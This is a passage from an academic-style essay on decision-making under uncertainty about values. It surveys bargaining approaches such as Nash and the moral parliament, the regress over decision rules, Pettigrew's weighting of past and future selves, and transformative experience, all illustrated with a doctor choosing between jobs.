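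Bostrom's example is someone with a credence of 0.9 in egoism and 0.1 in total utilitarianism. The parliament would mostly serve her own interests, but the utilitarian delegates could trade their influence on other issues for a concession on something they consider extremely important. She might donate part of her income to research on threats to humanity's survival and otherwise live selfishly. If she maximized expected value instead, she could easily have to give up nearly everything, whereas under My Favourite Theory she would give nothing.

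This is an attractive compromise, but the model doesn't specify how the delegates bargain. In *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024) call the model "extremely underspecified". They set the voting aside and try to make the bargaining precise.

### Bargaining between evaluators

In a bargaining problem, people can all gain by agreeing, but they disagree about which agreement to reach. The mathematician John Nash proposed a solution in 1950. For each possible agreement, work out how much each person would gain compared with the disagreement point, which is what happens if they don't agree. Then choose the agreement for which the product of the gains is largest. In their earlier working paper, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, treat moral theories as the bargainers and use the agent's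 credences as exponents:

N(a) = (v₁(a) − d₁)^p₁ × (v₂(a) − d₂)^p₂ × … ,

where dᵢ is the value of the disagreement point on evaluator i. Only options that leave no evaluator below that point are candidates. If the doctor's disagreement point is 0 on both evaluators, her options come out as follows:

| Option | Achievement (0.6) | Belonging (0.4) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B for sure | 10 or 0 | 0 or 10 | 0 |
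| Fair coin between A and B | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 60% chance of A, 40% chance of B | 6 | 4 | 5.10 |
| C in the variant | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C in the original | 7 | 7 | 7 |

In the original problem, C has the highest product and would still win at any credence in achievement between 0.3 and 0.7. In the variant, the lottery wins, but C would win if lotteries weren't available. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that the solution is always a lottery whose chances match the credences when there are only two basic options, the theories rank them in opposite orders, and the disagreement point gives each theory its worst result.

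The formula doesn't require evaluators to share a common scale. Multiplying the belonging evaluator's scores by 10 multiplies every product by 10^0.4, which leaves their order unchanged. Adding a constant to its scores has no effect either, because it raises the option and the disagreement point equally. The formula also avoids My Favourite Theory's problem with fine divisions. Two identical evaluators with credences of 0.3 each have the same effect as one with 0.6, because x^0.3 × x^0.3 = x^0.6.

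The formula's drawback is that it can't account for how much more is at stake on one theory than on another. Consider Martha again, with her credence of 0.1 that the cow matters. If the disagreement point is the worst result on each evaluator, then under bargaining she orders the steak with a probability of 0.9 and the tofu with a probability of 0.1. These probabilities are the same whether the steak is worth −99 or only −1 if the cow matters. This seems at least as bad as swamping, because a chance of doing something terrible should surely count for more the more terrible it is.

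It is also unclear what the disagreement point should be, since evaluators don't really negotiate and there is no actual outcome if they fail to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider the worst score on each evaluator, a lottery that selects each evaluator's top option with a probability equal to the credence in that evaluator, and doing nothing. The choice can change which option wins. Suppose we use the worst scores on the menu, and the doctor is again offered a fourth job that scores −90 on achievement and 0 on belonging. The disagreement point on achievement falls to −90, and the village now beats the town by about 37 to 34. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest using the worst scores on the Pareto frontier instead, which would exclude the fourth job. But they note that someone who uses range or variance to put evaluators on a common scale could make the same change.

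A more serious difficulty is deciding what counts as one decision. In their example, Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to spend a charitable budget on preventing human extinction or on helping homeless people nearby. She has a credence of 0.5 in each of two theories. The first mainly cares about where the money goes, and the second mainly cares about not killing:

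| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent extinction | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

(The first number in each cell is the first theory's score.) If she treats the two choices as one decision, then under bargaining she should let the two die and spend the money on preventing extinction, which scores 9 on both theories. If she treats them separately, she should toss a fair coin for each. Two independent tosses have an expected score of 0 on both theories, so bargaining over one decision at a time is worse on both. In principle she should consider all the decisions of her life together, but no one can do that. Maximizing expected value leads to the same choices either way if each theory's value for the pair of choices is the sum of its values for each.

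Bargaining also favours compromise. Maximising Nash's product is the same as maximising the credence-weighted average of the logarithms of the gains, which makes the agent averse to risk about which evaluator is correct. This can justify dividing a donation between two causes even when each extra dollar does as much good as the last. But in that case bargaining is oddly indifferent between a 60:40 split and a lottery that gives the whole sum to one cause with probability 0.6 and to the other with probability 0.4, because both have the same expected score from each evaluator. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who like to split their donations would be just as happy with the lottery.

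In 2019, they tentatively preferred expected value with evaluators scaled by a statistical method. In the published version (2024), they call it an open question whether that method or bargaining is better. Martha's case counts against both, since a statistical scale based only on steak and tofu would also ignore the stakes. But a statistical scale can be based on other decisions too, while bargaining can take them into account only by adding them to the negotiation.

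### Dividing one's resources

Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, imagines bargainers who each receive a share of the agent's resources in proportion to her credence in the theory they represent. Lloyd's working paper develops a similar idea, and Plant, Lloyd and Patrick Kaczmarek later defended a version they call Moral Marketplace Theory. Suppose Jane has a credence of 0.6 in the theory that favours deworming and 0.4 in the theory that favours soup kitchens. The theories' representatives then own 60% and 40% of her money. Neither has anything to offer the other, so Jane gives 60% to deworming and 40% to soup kitchens.

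The representatives can also trade, which matters when their plans would cancel out. In an example from Kaczmarek and colleagues, Jane is equally torn between a theory on which she should fund a fertility programme and one on which she should fund contraception. If f, c and m are the shares of her money that go to fertility, contraception and malaria nets, the two theories' scores are

10f − 10c + 3m and −10f + 10c + 3m.

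If each representative spends half the money on its favourite cause, both scores are 0. If they agree to spend everything on malaria nets, both scores are 3. Neither representative would switch to nets on its own, but both gain from a contract to switch together, and Nash's formula selects that contract.

Trade can also extend over time. In one of Lloyd's examples, two equally probable theories each control half of the agent's money now and half of what she receives later. One theory places the most value on a purchase she can make only now, and the other on a purchase she can make only later. If she spends each theory's share as that theory recommends, each theory scores 750. If the first theory controls all the money now and the second controls all of it later, each scores 1,100. This resembles Bostrom's idea that a minority theory can concentrate its influence on the issues it ranks as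 most important. To make such trades, the agent has to consider a long series of decisions together, as Jenny did.

The doctor can't split her time 60:40 between a research post in one city and a practice in another. For choices like hers, Lloyd starts with a lottery that gives each theory a share of the chances of deciding what she does. Lloyd then models the theories as bargainers that can replace the lottery with an option that scores higher on both. The lottery is worth 6 on achievement and 4 on belonging, so the town replaces it when the town scores 7 on each. In the variant, the town is no improvement on either theory, so the 60:40 lottery stands.

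Lloyd's version also differs from Nash's in how it chooses a deal. Nash's formula requires evaluators of vNM type, which rules out some theories that are averse to risk. It also puts cautious theories at a disadvantage. Suppose a health theory and a climate theory have credences of 0.6 and 0.4, and the health theory values a share h of the budget at the square root of h. If the disagreement point is a 60:40 lottery for the whole budget, Nash's formula gives health only about half the money, because its representative would accept less to avoid the lottery. Lloyd sees no reason why that should affect health's share. He measures a representative's satisfaction with a deal by the proportion of eligible deals that the representative likes no better than that deal. He then chooses the deal that makes the least satisfied representative as satisfied as possible.

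The proposal matches how many people want to divide their donations, and it prevents an unlikely theory from dominating the decision, since a theory with a credence of 0.01 starts with only 1% of the money. But it is less clear why theories should own shares. Two people who disagree about how to spend a joint account each have a claim to part of it, but Jane does no injustice to the theory that favours soup kitchens if she gives everything to deworming. She may want to split her donation because she values both causes, or because she thinks extra money does less good as a programme grows, and expected value can accommodate both reasons.

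### Doubting the rule

An agent who is unsure what is good may also be unsure which of these rules to follow. If the doctor is unsure only whether to follow expected value or the best worst case, this doesn't matter when the town scores 7, because both rules recommend it. In the variant they disagree, and she seems to need a second rule for choosing between them. But she may doubt that rule too, and so on without end. Tarsney's *Metanormative Regress* presents this as a challenge to everyone who thinks that doubts about value should affect what we do. If a rule applies only to people who accept it, someone with doubts at every level will never reach a rule she can act on.

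Andrew Sepielli, who discussed the regress in his 2010 doctoral thesis, has replied that a choice can be rational relative to some of an agent's doubts without being rational relative to all of them. Taking the research post may be rational given the doctor's doubts about value, while another choice is rational when her doubts about rules are also counted. This removes the apparent contradiction, but she still has to choose between the two.

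Tarsney concludes that at least one rule must apply to people whether or not they accept it. Weatherson and Harman would agree, but they think such rules are the true principles about what matters, which would leave no role for the doctor's credences in evaluators. For Tarsney, the rule is the enkratic principle, which is one level above those principles. In its familiar form, it requires people to do what they believe they ought to do. The doctor's beliefs about value can then still affect what she should do, but the enkratic principle applies to her even if she doubts it.

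The regress does seem to need a stopping point, but it is less clear that the regress determines where that point is. A defender of expected value could claim that her rule is the stopping point, and she would need a separate argument for that, as Tarsney does for his own choice.

In *Fixed-Point Solutions to the Regress Problem in Normative Uncertainty* (2021), Philip Trammell shows that the regress can converge. Suppose the rules at every level give each option a score for how worthwhile it is to choose, and meet some further conditions that are too weak to determine which rule is correct. Then, as the agent goes up the levels, the rival scores for each option in a finite menu approach a single value. She can act on those values without ever being certain of a rule. If the regress continues beyond all the finite levels, weaker conditions are enough.

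In the variant, the research post scores 6 by expected value and 0 by the best worst case. Suppose, for illustration, that the doctor has a credence of 0.5 in each rule, and divides her credence equally between averaging and taking the worst at every higher level. At the second level, averaging 6 and 0 gives 3, while the worst is still 0. At the third level the scores are 1.5 and 0, and the gap keeps halving until both are practically 0. The town scores 4 by every rule at every level, so she should take it.

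Convergence may be less reassuring than it sounds, because the cautious rule would also win if the doctor had a credence of only 0.01 in it at each level. Averaging would lower the research post's value from 6 to 5.94, then to about 5.88, and after 41 steps to below the town's 4. A rule that she almost certainly rejects would determine her choice. People object to evaluators with enormous stakes for the same reason.

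The two rules' numbers also needn't converge if her doubts shrink quickly enough. With credences in the cautious rule of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, averaging levels off at about 1.73, while the worst case stays at 0. Rules that only select an option, such as My Favourite Theory, produce no numbers to average at the next level. An agent who takes such rules seriously must first decide how much better the selected option is under each rule, which is the problem of comparing evaluators again, now applied to rules.

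## Giving weight to values one does not hold

If an agent maximises expected value, an evaluator in which she has no credence can't affect her choice. If the doctor were certain that achievement is what makes a life good, the belonging evaluator would add 0 × 10 = 0 to the value of the village practice, and no rescaling would change that. Some other rules also ignore such evaluators. Maximin, as Dietrich and Jabarian define it, skips evaluators with zero credence. In Nash's formula, a credence of zero becomes an exponent of zero, which turns any positive gain into 1. Unanimity and Levi's rule count every evaluator in the set, but someone still has to decide which evaluators the set includes.

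People often give weight to values they don't hold. Someone may keep a piano she never plays in case she wants to play it later, or finish a degree she cared about at eighteen but no longer does. Several justifications for this are possible, and one kind of choice is a good test of all of them.

Suppose the doctor's job could change her values. A few years in the research post would make her value only achievement, and a few years in the village would make her value only belonging. Either way, she would then score her own life 10. The town would leave her values as they are. The first two choices are self-endorsing, because making either one would lead her to approve of it. (The philosophers Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden call such choices self-reinforcing.) Suppose she could also take a dull job, which scores 0 on both evaluators, along with a pill that would make her content with anything.

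| Option | Her score now | Her later score for the life she gets |
|---|---|---|
| Research post | 6 | 10 |
| Village practice | 4 | 10 |
| Post in a town | 7 | 7 |
| Dull job with the pill | 0 | 10 |

Her scores now are the expected values that follow from her credences of 0.6 and 0.4.

### Values she might be wrong not to hold

An agent's held evaluator expresses what she values now. Suppose the doctor wants and works for achievement, and village life doesn't appeal to her. She can still have a credence of 0.4 that belonging is what makes a life good, because she can lack a value without being certain that it is mistaken. The belonging evaluator then counts in the same way as any other evaluator.

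This is the least controversial reason, but it covers only evaluators that the agent thinks might be correct. It doesn't help an Ethical Subjectivist, who thinks there is nothing to be correct about. It also doesn't require an agent to give some credence to every view anyone has defended, which would mean including evaluators with enormous stakes.

The doctor's later values might matter as evidence about what is good. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) describes an objectivist as someone who thinks a person's values reflect her beliefs about what is objectively valuable. On that view, the doctor needn't give separate weight to her past values, because her present beliefs should already incorporate whatever she knew then. But her later self might know more than she does, so she might have reason to defer to it.

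But self-endorsement is not evidence. Suppose the doctor has a probability of 0.95 of ending up devoted to achievement if she takes the research post, whether or not achievement is what matters. By Bayes' rule, her credence in achievement after this happened should be

(0.6 × 0.95) / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.95) = 0.6,

which is what it was before. The same applies to the village and the pill. On this ground she should therefore go by her present scores and take the town.

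### Tastes she may have later

An agent may also take an evaluator into account because she might come to have it, even if she has no doubts about what is good. In economics, the classic treatment is Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*. His agent chooses a menu now and will pick one thing from it later. If she learns which evaluator she has before she picks, a menu M is worth

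V(M) = Σ pᵢ × (the highest vᵢ(a) of any option a in M).

Here pᵢ is her probability of having evaluator i when she picks. Suppose that the doctor's jobs don't affect her values after all, and that she will find out what she wants before she has to accept a job:

| Menu | She wants achievement (0.6) | She wants belonging (0.4) | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A}: research post | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| {B}: village practice | 0 | 10 | 4 |
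| {C}: post in a town | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| {A, C} | 10 | 7 | 8.8 |
| {A, B} | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The town is the best single post, but keeping the other two open is better still. The doctor should be willing to give up up to three points to delay her decision. If she already knew what she would want, {A, B} would be worth exactly as much as the better of {A} and {B}. So if she strictly prefers {A, B} to each of them, she is unsure of her later tastes.

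Kreps worked in the other direction, from choices among menus to the possible tastes behind them. He proved that if those choices meet some mild conditions, the agent chooses as if she had a list of possible later tastes and added up the best she could get under each. But more than one list can fit. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, give an example that we can turn into a dinner. A diner likes menus better the more dishes they have, and there are three dishes. Two quite different lists explain her preferences:

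| Dish | List 1: taste 1 | Taste 2 | Taste 3 | List 2: taste 1 | Taste 2 | Taste 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Pasta | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Curry | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

To score a menu, we take the highest number under each taste and add the three. A menu with one dish scores 4 on the first list and 3 on the second. On both lists, any two dishes score 5 and all three score 6. Both lists therefore rank menus by number of dishes, although they have no tastes in common.

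Dekel and colleagues solve this by putting lotteries on the menu. Suppose the diner can have either fish or a coin toss between pasta and curry. This menu scores 5 on the first list and 4.5 on the second. If we add a coin toss between fish and pasta, the score stays at 5 on the first list but rises to 5 on the second. We can therefore tell which list is hers by whether she values the extra option. In general, essentially one list fits an agent's choices, provided that every taste on it satisfies expected utility theory. Such a list exists if, among other conditions, the agent doesn't care whether she can also randomise over the items on a menu. (Dekel and colleagues later published a corrigendum strengthening two of their axioms, which had been too weak for the results.) They leave open whether she really foresees these tastes or only behaves as if she did.

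Even then, choices among menus reveal the tastes but not the agent's credences in them, for the same reason that we couldn't work out the doctor's credences from her choices among posts. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, points out that models like Kreps's can't separate tastes from beliefs about them, and responds by letting choices among menus depend on outside information. Ahn and Sarver also use the agent's final choice from the menu. If people like the doctor choose {A, B} and 40% of them end up in the village, that is a reason to put the probability of wanting it at 0.4. Comparing the two stages can also reveal tastes that an agent overlooked when she chose her menu.

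People don't always have a reason to satisfy a taste they expect to have. Kreps assumed that adding options to a menu never makes it worse, but Dekel and colleagues drop this assumption because people sometimes want to restrict themselves. Someone on a diet may choose a restaurant that serves no puddings because she expects to want one. Economists often treat temptation as a brief change in preferences. Pettigrew thinks that someone who gives in to temptation usually still has her old values and fails to act on them, which would explain why she feels torn. If so, the dieter's desire for pudding isn't one of her values, even when she gives in to it.

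This ground does poorly on the test. If we again assume that the job determines what the doctor wants, she gains nothing by keeping {A, B} open, because she won't learn anything before she has to pick. If she aims only to satisfy her later tastes, the research post, the village and the dull job with the pill all score 10, and the town comes last with 7. Pettigrew rejects this aim because it gives too little weight to what a person values now. The aim is sensible in other cases. In one of his examples, Erik can pay £50 for a theme park trip that he would take at ninety, when he probably won't enjoy it. He would be foolish to decide by his present love of rollercoasters but, unlike the doctor's choice, his decision won't affect what he enjoys at ninety.

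### The claims of past and future selves

Evaluators have no claim to fair treatment, but a later self may have one, because that self will have to live with what the doctor chooses. Pettigrew argues that we should therefore think of a person as something like a company. Its members are her selves at different times, and her present self is the chief executive, who decides for all of them.

She can use her own credences, he argues, because all her selves want true beliefs and she is making the best use of the evidence she has. But if there are no objectively correct values, her selves have no shared goal of that kind for their values. A later self could reasonably complain if she consulted only her own. She should therefore use a weighted average:

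V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × Σ αᵢ × uᵢ(s).

Each state s specifies what the world is like and what the doctor values at each time, and P(s | a) is her present credence in s on the supposition that she does a. The number uᵢ(s) is how much her self at time i values the world in that state. The weights αᵢ add up to 1 and can vary from state to state. They measure how much each self counts, not how likely it is to be right, so a self can have weight even if the doctor is certain it is mistaken.

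Pettigrew thinks that rationality places few limits on the weights but that some considerations are relevant to them. Following the philosopher Derek Parfit, he suggests giving more weight to selves with closer connections to the present one. He discusses three kinds of connection:

- Sacrifice: the present self may have benefited from what an earlier self gave up.
- Shared mental life: the two selves may have many memories, beliefs and experiences in common.
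- Shared values: the two selves may care about similar things.

The most surprising case is giving weight to values that someone has abandoned. In Pettigrew's example, Blandine always wanted to be in a band, and she gave up time with her friends to practise and study. Two weeks ago she lost interest, and now she wants to study physics. Richard Brandt thought it would be strange for someone to decide partly on the basis of what she wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew compares Blandine with Roshni, whose late grandmother gave up a great deal for her education and hoped she would go to university. He argues that Roshni can reasonably take her grandmother's hopes into account, so Blandine can do the same for her earlier selves, and is sometimes obliged to.

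One might object that Roshni's grandmother died with her hopes intact, whereas Blandine changed her mind. Pettigrew replies that Blandine's earlier selves also ceased to exist without giving up their values. This reply makes a change of plans sound much more like a death than most people would accept. It is easier to accept that Blandine may honour her old ambition than that she wrongs anyone by dropping it.

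### What happens when later selves get a vote

Suppose the doctor gives her later self a weight of w and her present self 1 − w. The research post is then worth 6 + 4w, the village 4 + 6w, the town 7, and the dull job with the pill 10w. The research post is worth more than the town when w is above 0.25. The village is never worth more than the research post, because both later selves are equally satisfied and her present self prefers the research post.

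This result seems reasonable at moderate weights, but equal weights create a problem. If the doctor counts one self for each of the next forty years, and her values change after the first year, then w is 0.975. The research post is worth 9.9, the village 9.85 and the dull job with the pill 9.75, all far ahead of the town. Equal weights imply that people should often change their values to fit the world instead of changing the world, which Pettigrew calls the Stoic objection. In one of his cases, someone can either fight oppression or learn to approve of it. Suppose that her past, present and future selves all value the result of fighting at 5. If she gives in, her past and present selves value the result at 4, but her future self values it at 8. The averages are 5 for fighting and about 5.3 for giving in, so with equal weights she should give in.

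He argues that an agent should usually give less weight to values further from her present ones. Only values that bear on the decision count towards this distance, so a later self loses no weight for disagreeing with her about something that will never happen. He adds that we might give no weight to selves with impermissible values, such as a self who has come to approve of oppression.

Distance also matters in Pettigrew's example of Fernando, who can commit himself now to giving away a tenth of his pension but knows that he will later want to keep the money for his children. Pettigrew says the present Fernando needn't give in however strong that later wish is, because more extreme wishes get less weight. But the weight has to fall fast enough. If the wish becomes ten times as strong and its weight falls to a fifth of what it was, its influence doubles. The same problem arises with the pill.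 If a stronger pill made the doctor's later self score the dull job at 100, a weight of 0.1 would make that job worth 10, more than any of the others at the same weight.

Pettigrew's rule also needs a closer comparison between evaluators than expected value normally does. Adding a constant to all of one evaluator's scores normally leaves the ranking of options unchanged. But when each option brings about a different self, adding 5 to all the village self's scores raises only the village. With w at 0.5, the village would rise from 7 to 9.5 and overtake the research post at 8, even though the village self's preferences would be the same. So the doctor has to know how satisfied each self would be, as well as how much it would prefer one life to another.

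Someone who is content with anything gives every life the same score, so her evaluator would make no difference in an ordinary evaluator set. The pill affects the choice here only because her evaluator's score of 10 counts towards one option and not the others.

People often argue for a self-endorsing choice by saying "I'll be glad I did it". Pettigrew thinks this is always bad reasoning, because it ignores what the person values now and compares the wrong things. After a few years in the research post, the doctor would score that life at 10 and the village at 0. But her rule compares the research self's score for the research post with the village self's score for the village, so it never uses the 0.

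He illustrates this with a choice between two meals, to which we can add numbers. The first begins with a pill that makes the diner value lemon sorbet at 8 and chocolate ice cream at 9, and ends with the sorbet. The second begins with a pill that makes her value them at −6 and −5, and ends with the ice cream. Whichever meal she chooses, she will prefer the ice cream to the sorbet. She should still choose the first, because she will value the sorbet at 8 there, and the ice cream at only −5 in the second. This seems right for desserts, where only enjoyment matters, but it is less clear for careers, where the doctor may care about more than how pleased she will be.

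The weights can also change as she gets older, and her preferences will change with them. Someone who pays for a ticket to one musical in the morning and then pays to swap it for another in the afternoon may end up with a ticket she could have had for nothing. Pettigrew argues that this doesn't make her irrational, because no single set of preferences would have served both her morning self and her afternoon self better in every choice they might face.

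*Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), Pettigrew's short essay restating his view for Open for Debate, concludes that duties to one's other selves limit the weights without fixing them. Someone who doesn't currently want a child can therefore rationally adopt one because of the weight she gives to the parent she would become. This claim is more modest than the formula suggests. It permits giving weight to later selves' values, but it doesn't determine whether the doctor's w should be 0.2, which means taking the town, or 0.3, which means taking the research post.

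### Experiences that nobody can judge in advance

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences teach us things that we can't learn in any other way. Someone who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room doesn't know what it is like to see red, and someone without children may not know what it is like to be a parent. If how much she would value being a parent depends partly on what it is like, she can't know that value before she decides, and therefore can't work out the expected utility of having a child.

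Pettigrew's reply, which several other philosophers have also made, is to treat the unknown value as one more thing to be uncertain about. Suppose, with his illustrative numbers, that 30% of parents value being a parent at −12, 60% at 3 and 10% at 10. A person who knows nothing else relevant might use these figures as her credences. The expected value is

(0.3 × −12) + (0.6 × 3) + (0.1 × 10) = −0.8.

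If staying childless is worth 0, she should prefer it by a small margin. She needs to know how likely she is to value being a parent to each degree, but not what being a parent is like.

Paul objects that a person who decides this way is alienated from her own choice, since she is relying on statistics about strangers. Pettigrew answers that she uses the statistics as evidence about herself. This differs from letting the majority settle a moral question, because the majority's opinion isn't evidence of what she herself thinks. Paul proposes instead that the person decide whether she wants to discover what the experience is like. Pettigrew thinks this leaves out too much, because a prospective parent has many other reasons for and against having a child. He sees no better case for ignoring all of them than for considering only, say, the moral value of the outcome.

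Sarah Moss raises a different objection, that credences based on figures for all parents don't amount to knowledge, because those figures may not hold for adoptive parents or parents with little family support. She thinks a serious decision should rest on knowledge. Pettigrew thinks this asks for too much, since credences can be justified without being knowledge. He adds that the same worry applies to a physician who uses trial results to treat a patient, so it isn't specific to new experiences.

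Pettigrew's reply seems to answer Paul's objection, but it only helps someone estimate how satisfied she will be. If everyone who took the contentment pill rated their life a 10, the doctor could be almost certain that she would too, but she would still have to decide how much weight to give that rating.

### Deferring to an idealised self

Some philosophers think what is good for a person is whatever she would want if she knew all the relevant facts and had reflected on them properly. The doctor might want the research post only because she doesn't realise how much of her time would go on grant applications, or because she hopes to impress her father and hasn't noticed that this is her motive. An idealised version of her would make neither mistake, and might hold values she doesn't hold now.

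If there is a fact about which evaluator is correct, the idealised self is a kind of expert. The doctor has reason to defer to it because it is more likely to be right, so its evaluator gets weight through her credences about which evaluator is correct. The more ambitious view is that the idealised self's attitudes make things good for her. On this view, it is hard to say which kind of reflection is ideal. There is no right answer beyond the one that reflection produces, so nobody can test a method of reflection for accuracy, as one can test a clock.

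Suppose that most people who spend a year in a monastery want to stay, although the monks tell them nothing false. The year could be part of proper reflection, since it taught them about a life they didn't understand, or it could simply have changed them. If the doctor decides by her present standards, she treats those standards as final. If she asks what her idealised self would decide, she must already know which self that is. A self with vastly more knowledge might also want things that she couldn't begin to understand, and it isn't obvious that she should choose one of them over a life she can see is good.

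She could instead consult her existing wishes about what to value. In another of Pettigrew's examples, Giang values seriousness in everything but would like to value it slightly less. Pettigrew doesn't let such wishes settle what a person should do, because they would then override everything else the person wants. But Giang's wish does seem to give him some reason to spend time with his more frivolous friend.

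The answer for the self-endorsing choice depends on the method of reflection. If ideal reflection includes living each life, the doctor may favour whichever life she tries first. The pill seems easier to exclude, because it would make her approve of any life. But love for one's family is similar in one respect, since a person would probably have loved whichever family she grew up in, and few people would conclude that her love should count for nothing.

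### Choosing without knowing one's values

Harsanyi's impartial observer doesn't know whose life she will lead or what she will value. An agent could imagine herself in that position whatever her credences are. If the doctor imagined having an equal chance of either evaluator, she would value the research post and the village at 5 and the town at 7. The belonging evaluator would have a weight of one-half even if she were certain of the achievement evaluator.

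Harsanyi proved two theorems with similar formulas, but Dietrich and Jabarian explain that only the impartial observer theorem closely resembles uncertainty about value. In the other, the Aggregation Theorem, the weights are coefficients in a formula for a society's preferences, not probabilities. Even the observer's formula adds up von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which may not measure how good anything is.

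It is also less clear why the doctor should imagine being ignorant. There is good reason to do so when people's interests conflict, because a judge who doesn't know which person she will be can't favour herself. The doctor has no similar reason to set aside what she believes about value. She also has no obvious list of evaluators to draw from, since nobody can count all the values a person might have had in the way that the observer can count the members of a society.

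The test is ambiguous in another way, because the original position doesn't specify whether the doctor should treat her values as independent of her job. In Harsanyi's theorem, the observer ranks pairs of an outcome and the person who faces it. If the doctor treats her values as independent, the town ranks highest. If she takes into account that the research post comes with a love of achievement and the village with a love of belonging, both pairs are worth 10, and so is the dull job with the pill.

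One version of this idea uses ignorance that the agent really had. An "updateless" agent follows the plan that was best by her original credences, even after she has learned more. Suppose Martha began with a credence of 0.5 that the cow matters and is now certain that it doesn't. If each evaluator scores only what happens in the case where it is correct, her best plan was to eat steak if she learned that the cow didn't matter and tofu if she learned that it did. She can therefore order the steak whether or not she updates.

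But an evaluator may also rank what happens in the case where its rival is correct. Suppose that eating steak when the cow doesn't matter is worth 1 according to the first evaluator and −3 according to the second. Planning to eat steak in that case is then worth (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × −3) = −1, so Martha should have planned to eat tofu whatever she learned. If she sticks to that plan after learning that the cow doesn't matter, she gives up steak because of an evaluator she is now sure is wrong.

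When someone says that eating cows would be wrong even if she had learned that they don't matter, she may mean only that she would have learned something false, which ordinary probability theory can represent as doubt about her evidence. If she means it literally, she is judging the case where cows don't matter by an evaluator that is mistaken in that case. This isn't plainly incoherent, since someone who hates cruelty may hate it under every hypothesis about what matters. We could limit the influence of an evaluator that also ranks outcomes in cases where it is mistaken by giving every evaluator a fixed amount of concern to divide between the cases. It would then have less influence on the case where it is correct, much as if it had a lower probability there. But it is hard to see why Martha should give an evaluator more weight in choosing her dinner because it also ranks what happens when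 it is wrong. The updateless approach wouldn't support the pill, since the doctor never had any credence in the evaluator that the pill would produce.

### Which evaluators to refuse

The doctor can ask whether to become one of her later selves, and how to treat the one she will become. If she has already accepted the village practice, she would be foolish to buy a house an hour from her family on the grounds that she doesn't yet care about belonging. Her later self will have to live there, so that self's values should carry a lot of weight. But if she goes to the town instead, the self who values only belonging will never exist, and so cannot complain that she ignored it.

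Pettigrew's argument from complaints is therefore strongest for selves who will exist whatever the agent decides, such as Erik at ninety or Fernando in retirement. His formula doesn't make this distinction, because it counts each self in any state where that self exists. Prospective parents often treat the love they would come to feel as a reason to have a child, but they also tend to think already that such love is good to have in one's life. If so, it counts by their present values, without giving weight to a self who doesn't exist yet.

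The doctor can treat contentment in the same way. Suppose that both of her present evaluators add 2 points to the original scores for being wholly content with one's life, and that the town wouldn't make her wholly content. The research post is then worth 8, the town 7, the village 6 and the dull job with the pill 2. The research post wins, but not because it is self-endorsing, since the village and the job with the pill get the same two points. A stronger pill wouldn't raise the job's score, because her present evaluators determine how much contentment is worth.

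She could still use the research self's evaluator to judge how her life was going, without using it to decide what she should do. She also shouldn't refuse an evaluator just because she doesn't hold it, especially if she might come to hold it by learning something relevant. Someone brought up to approve of oppression could reject every evaluator that rates it as bad, on the grounds that only her present values count.

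A severely depressed patient is a harder case because a drug that would help her might seem no different from the contentment pill. She may see no point in feeling better, so by her present values she might refuse the drug. But she probably valued feeling well before her illness, and the drug might restore her ability to tell a good life from a bad one. The contentment pill would take that ability away from the doctor, who would then give the research post, the village and a prison cell the same score. The doctor therefore has good reason to ignore that score when deciding whether to take the pill.

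## Assessing oneself with more than one's own evaluator

After the contentment pill, the doctor would give her life full marks whatever it was like. An agent can get full marks just as easily without a pill if she uses the same evaluator to make a choice and to judge it. Suppose the doctor holds only the achievement evaluator, v₁, and has taken the research post. The post scores 10 on v₁ and no other option scores higher, so she concludes that she chose well.

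### Why the top mark is no evidence

She would have reached the same conclusion with any other evaluator, because the option that v₁ ranks highest gets v₁'s highest score, whatever function v₁ is. With the belonging evaluator, v₂, she would have taken the village practice and given it a 10. If she had ranked jobs by the length of the hospital's name, she would have taken the job at the hospital with the longest name and given that the top mark.

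Bayes' rule leads to the same conclusion. The probability that her choice gets the top mark is 1 whether or not v₁ is correct, so getting the top mark shouldn't change anyone's credence in v₁.

The doctor can still discover other mistakes when she judges herself by v₁. She may have overlooked a better research post, added up the numbers wrongly or given in to temptation. She may also find out that she didn't win the grant, so that the post is worth 2 instead of 10. In each case she learns how good her choice was according to v₁, but not whether v₁ was a good evaluator to use.

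To learn anything about her standard, she needs to assess her choice with a score she didn't use to make it. Adding more evaluators to the formula she uses to choose doesn't give her one. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4, she would choose the town because it has the highest expected value across evaluators, so she would also get the top mark if her choice were scored by expected value.

### Separate scores and threshold weights

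As an illustration, we can score the doctor's options on both evaluators, although she holds only v₁, and ask how much weight v₁ needs for each option to come first:

| Option | Achievement, v₁ | Belonging, v₂ | Best if the weight on v₁ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: research post | 10 | 0 | 0.7 or more |
| C: post in a town | 7 | 7 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| B: village practice | 0 | 10 | 0.3 or less |

These are the same thresholds as for her credence in achievement. By choosing A over C, she gained 3 points on v₁ and lost 7 on v₂, and the threshold for A is the loss divided by the sum of the two:

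7 / (3 + 7) = 0.7.

The doctor can report this figure even if she gives v₂ no credence, just as an atheist can say what a religion forbids. She and anyone affected by her decision can use it to see how much the decision depends on v₁ being right. The figure doesn't give her a reason to change her mind, and the grounds for giving weight to an evaluator one doesn't hold are a separate matter.

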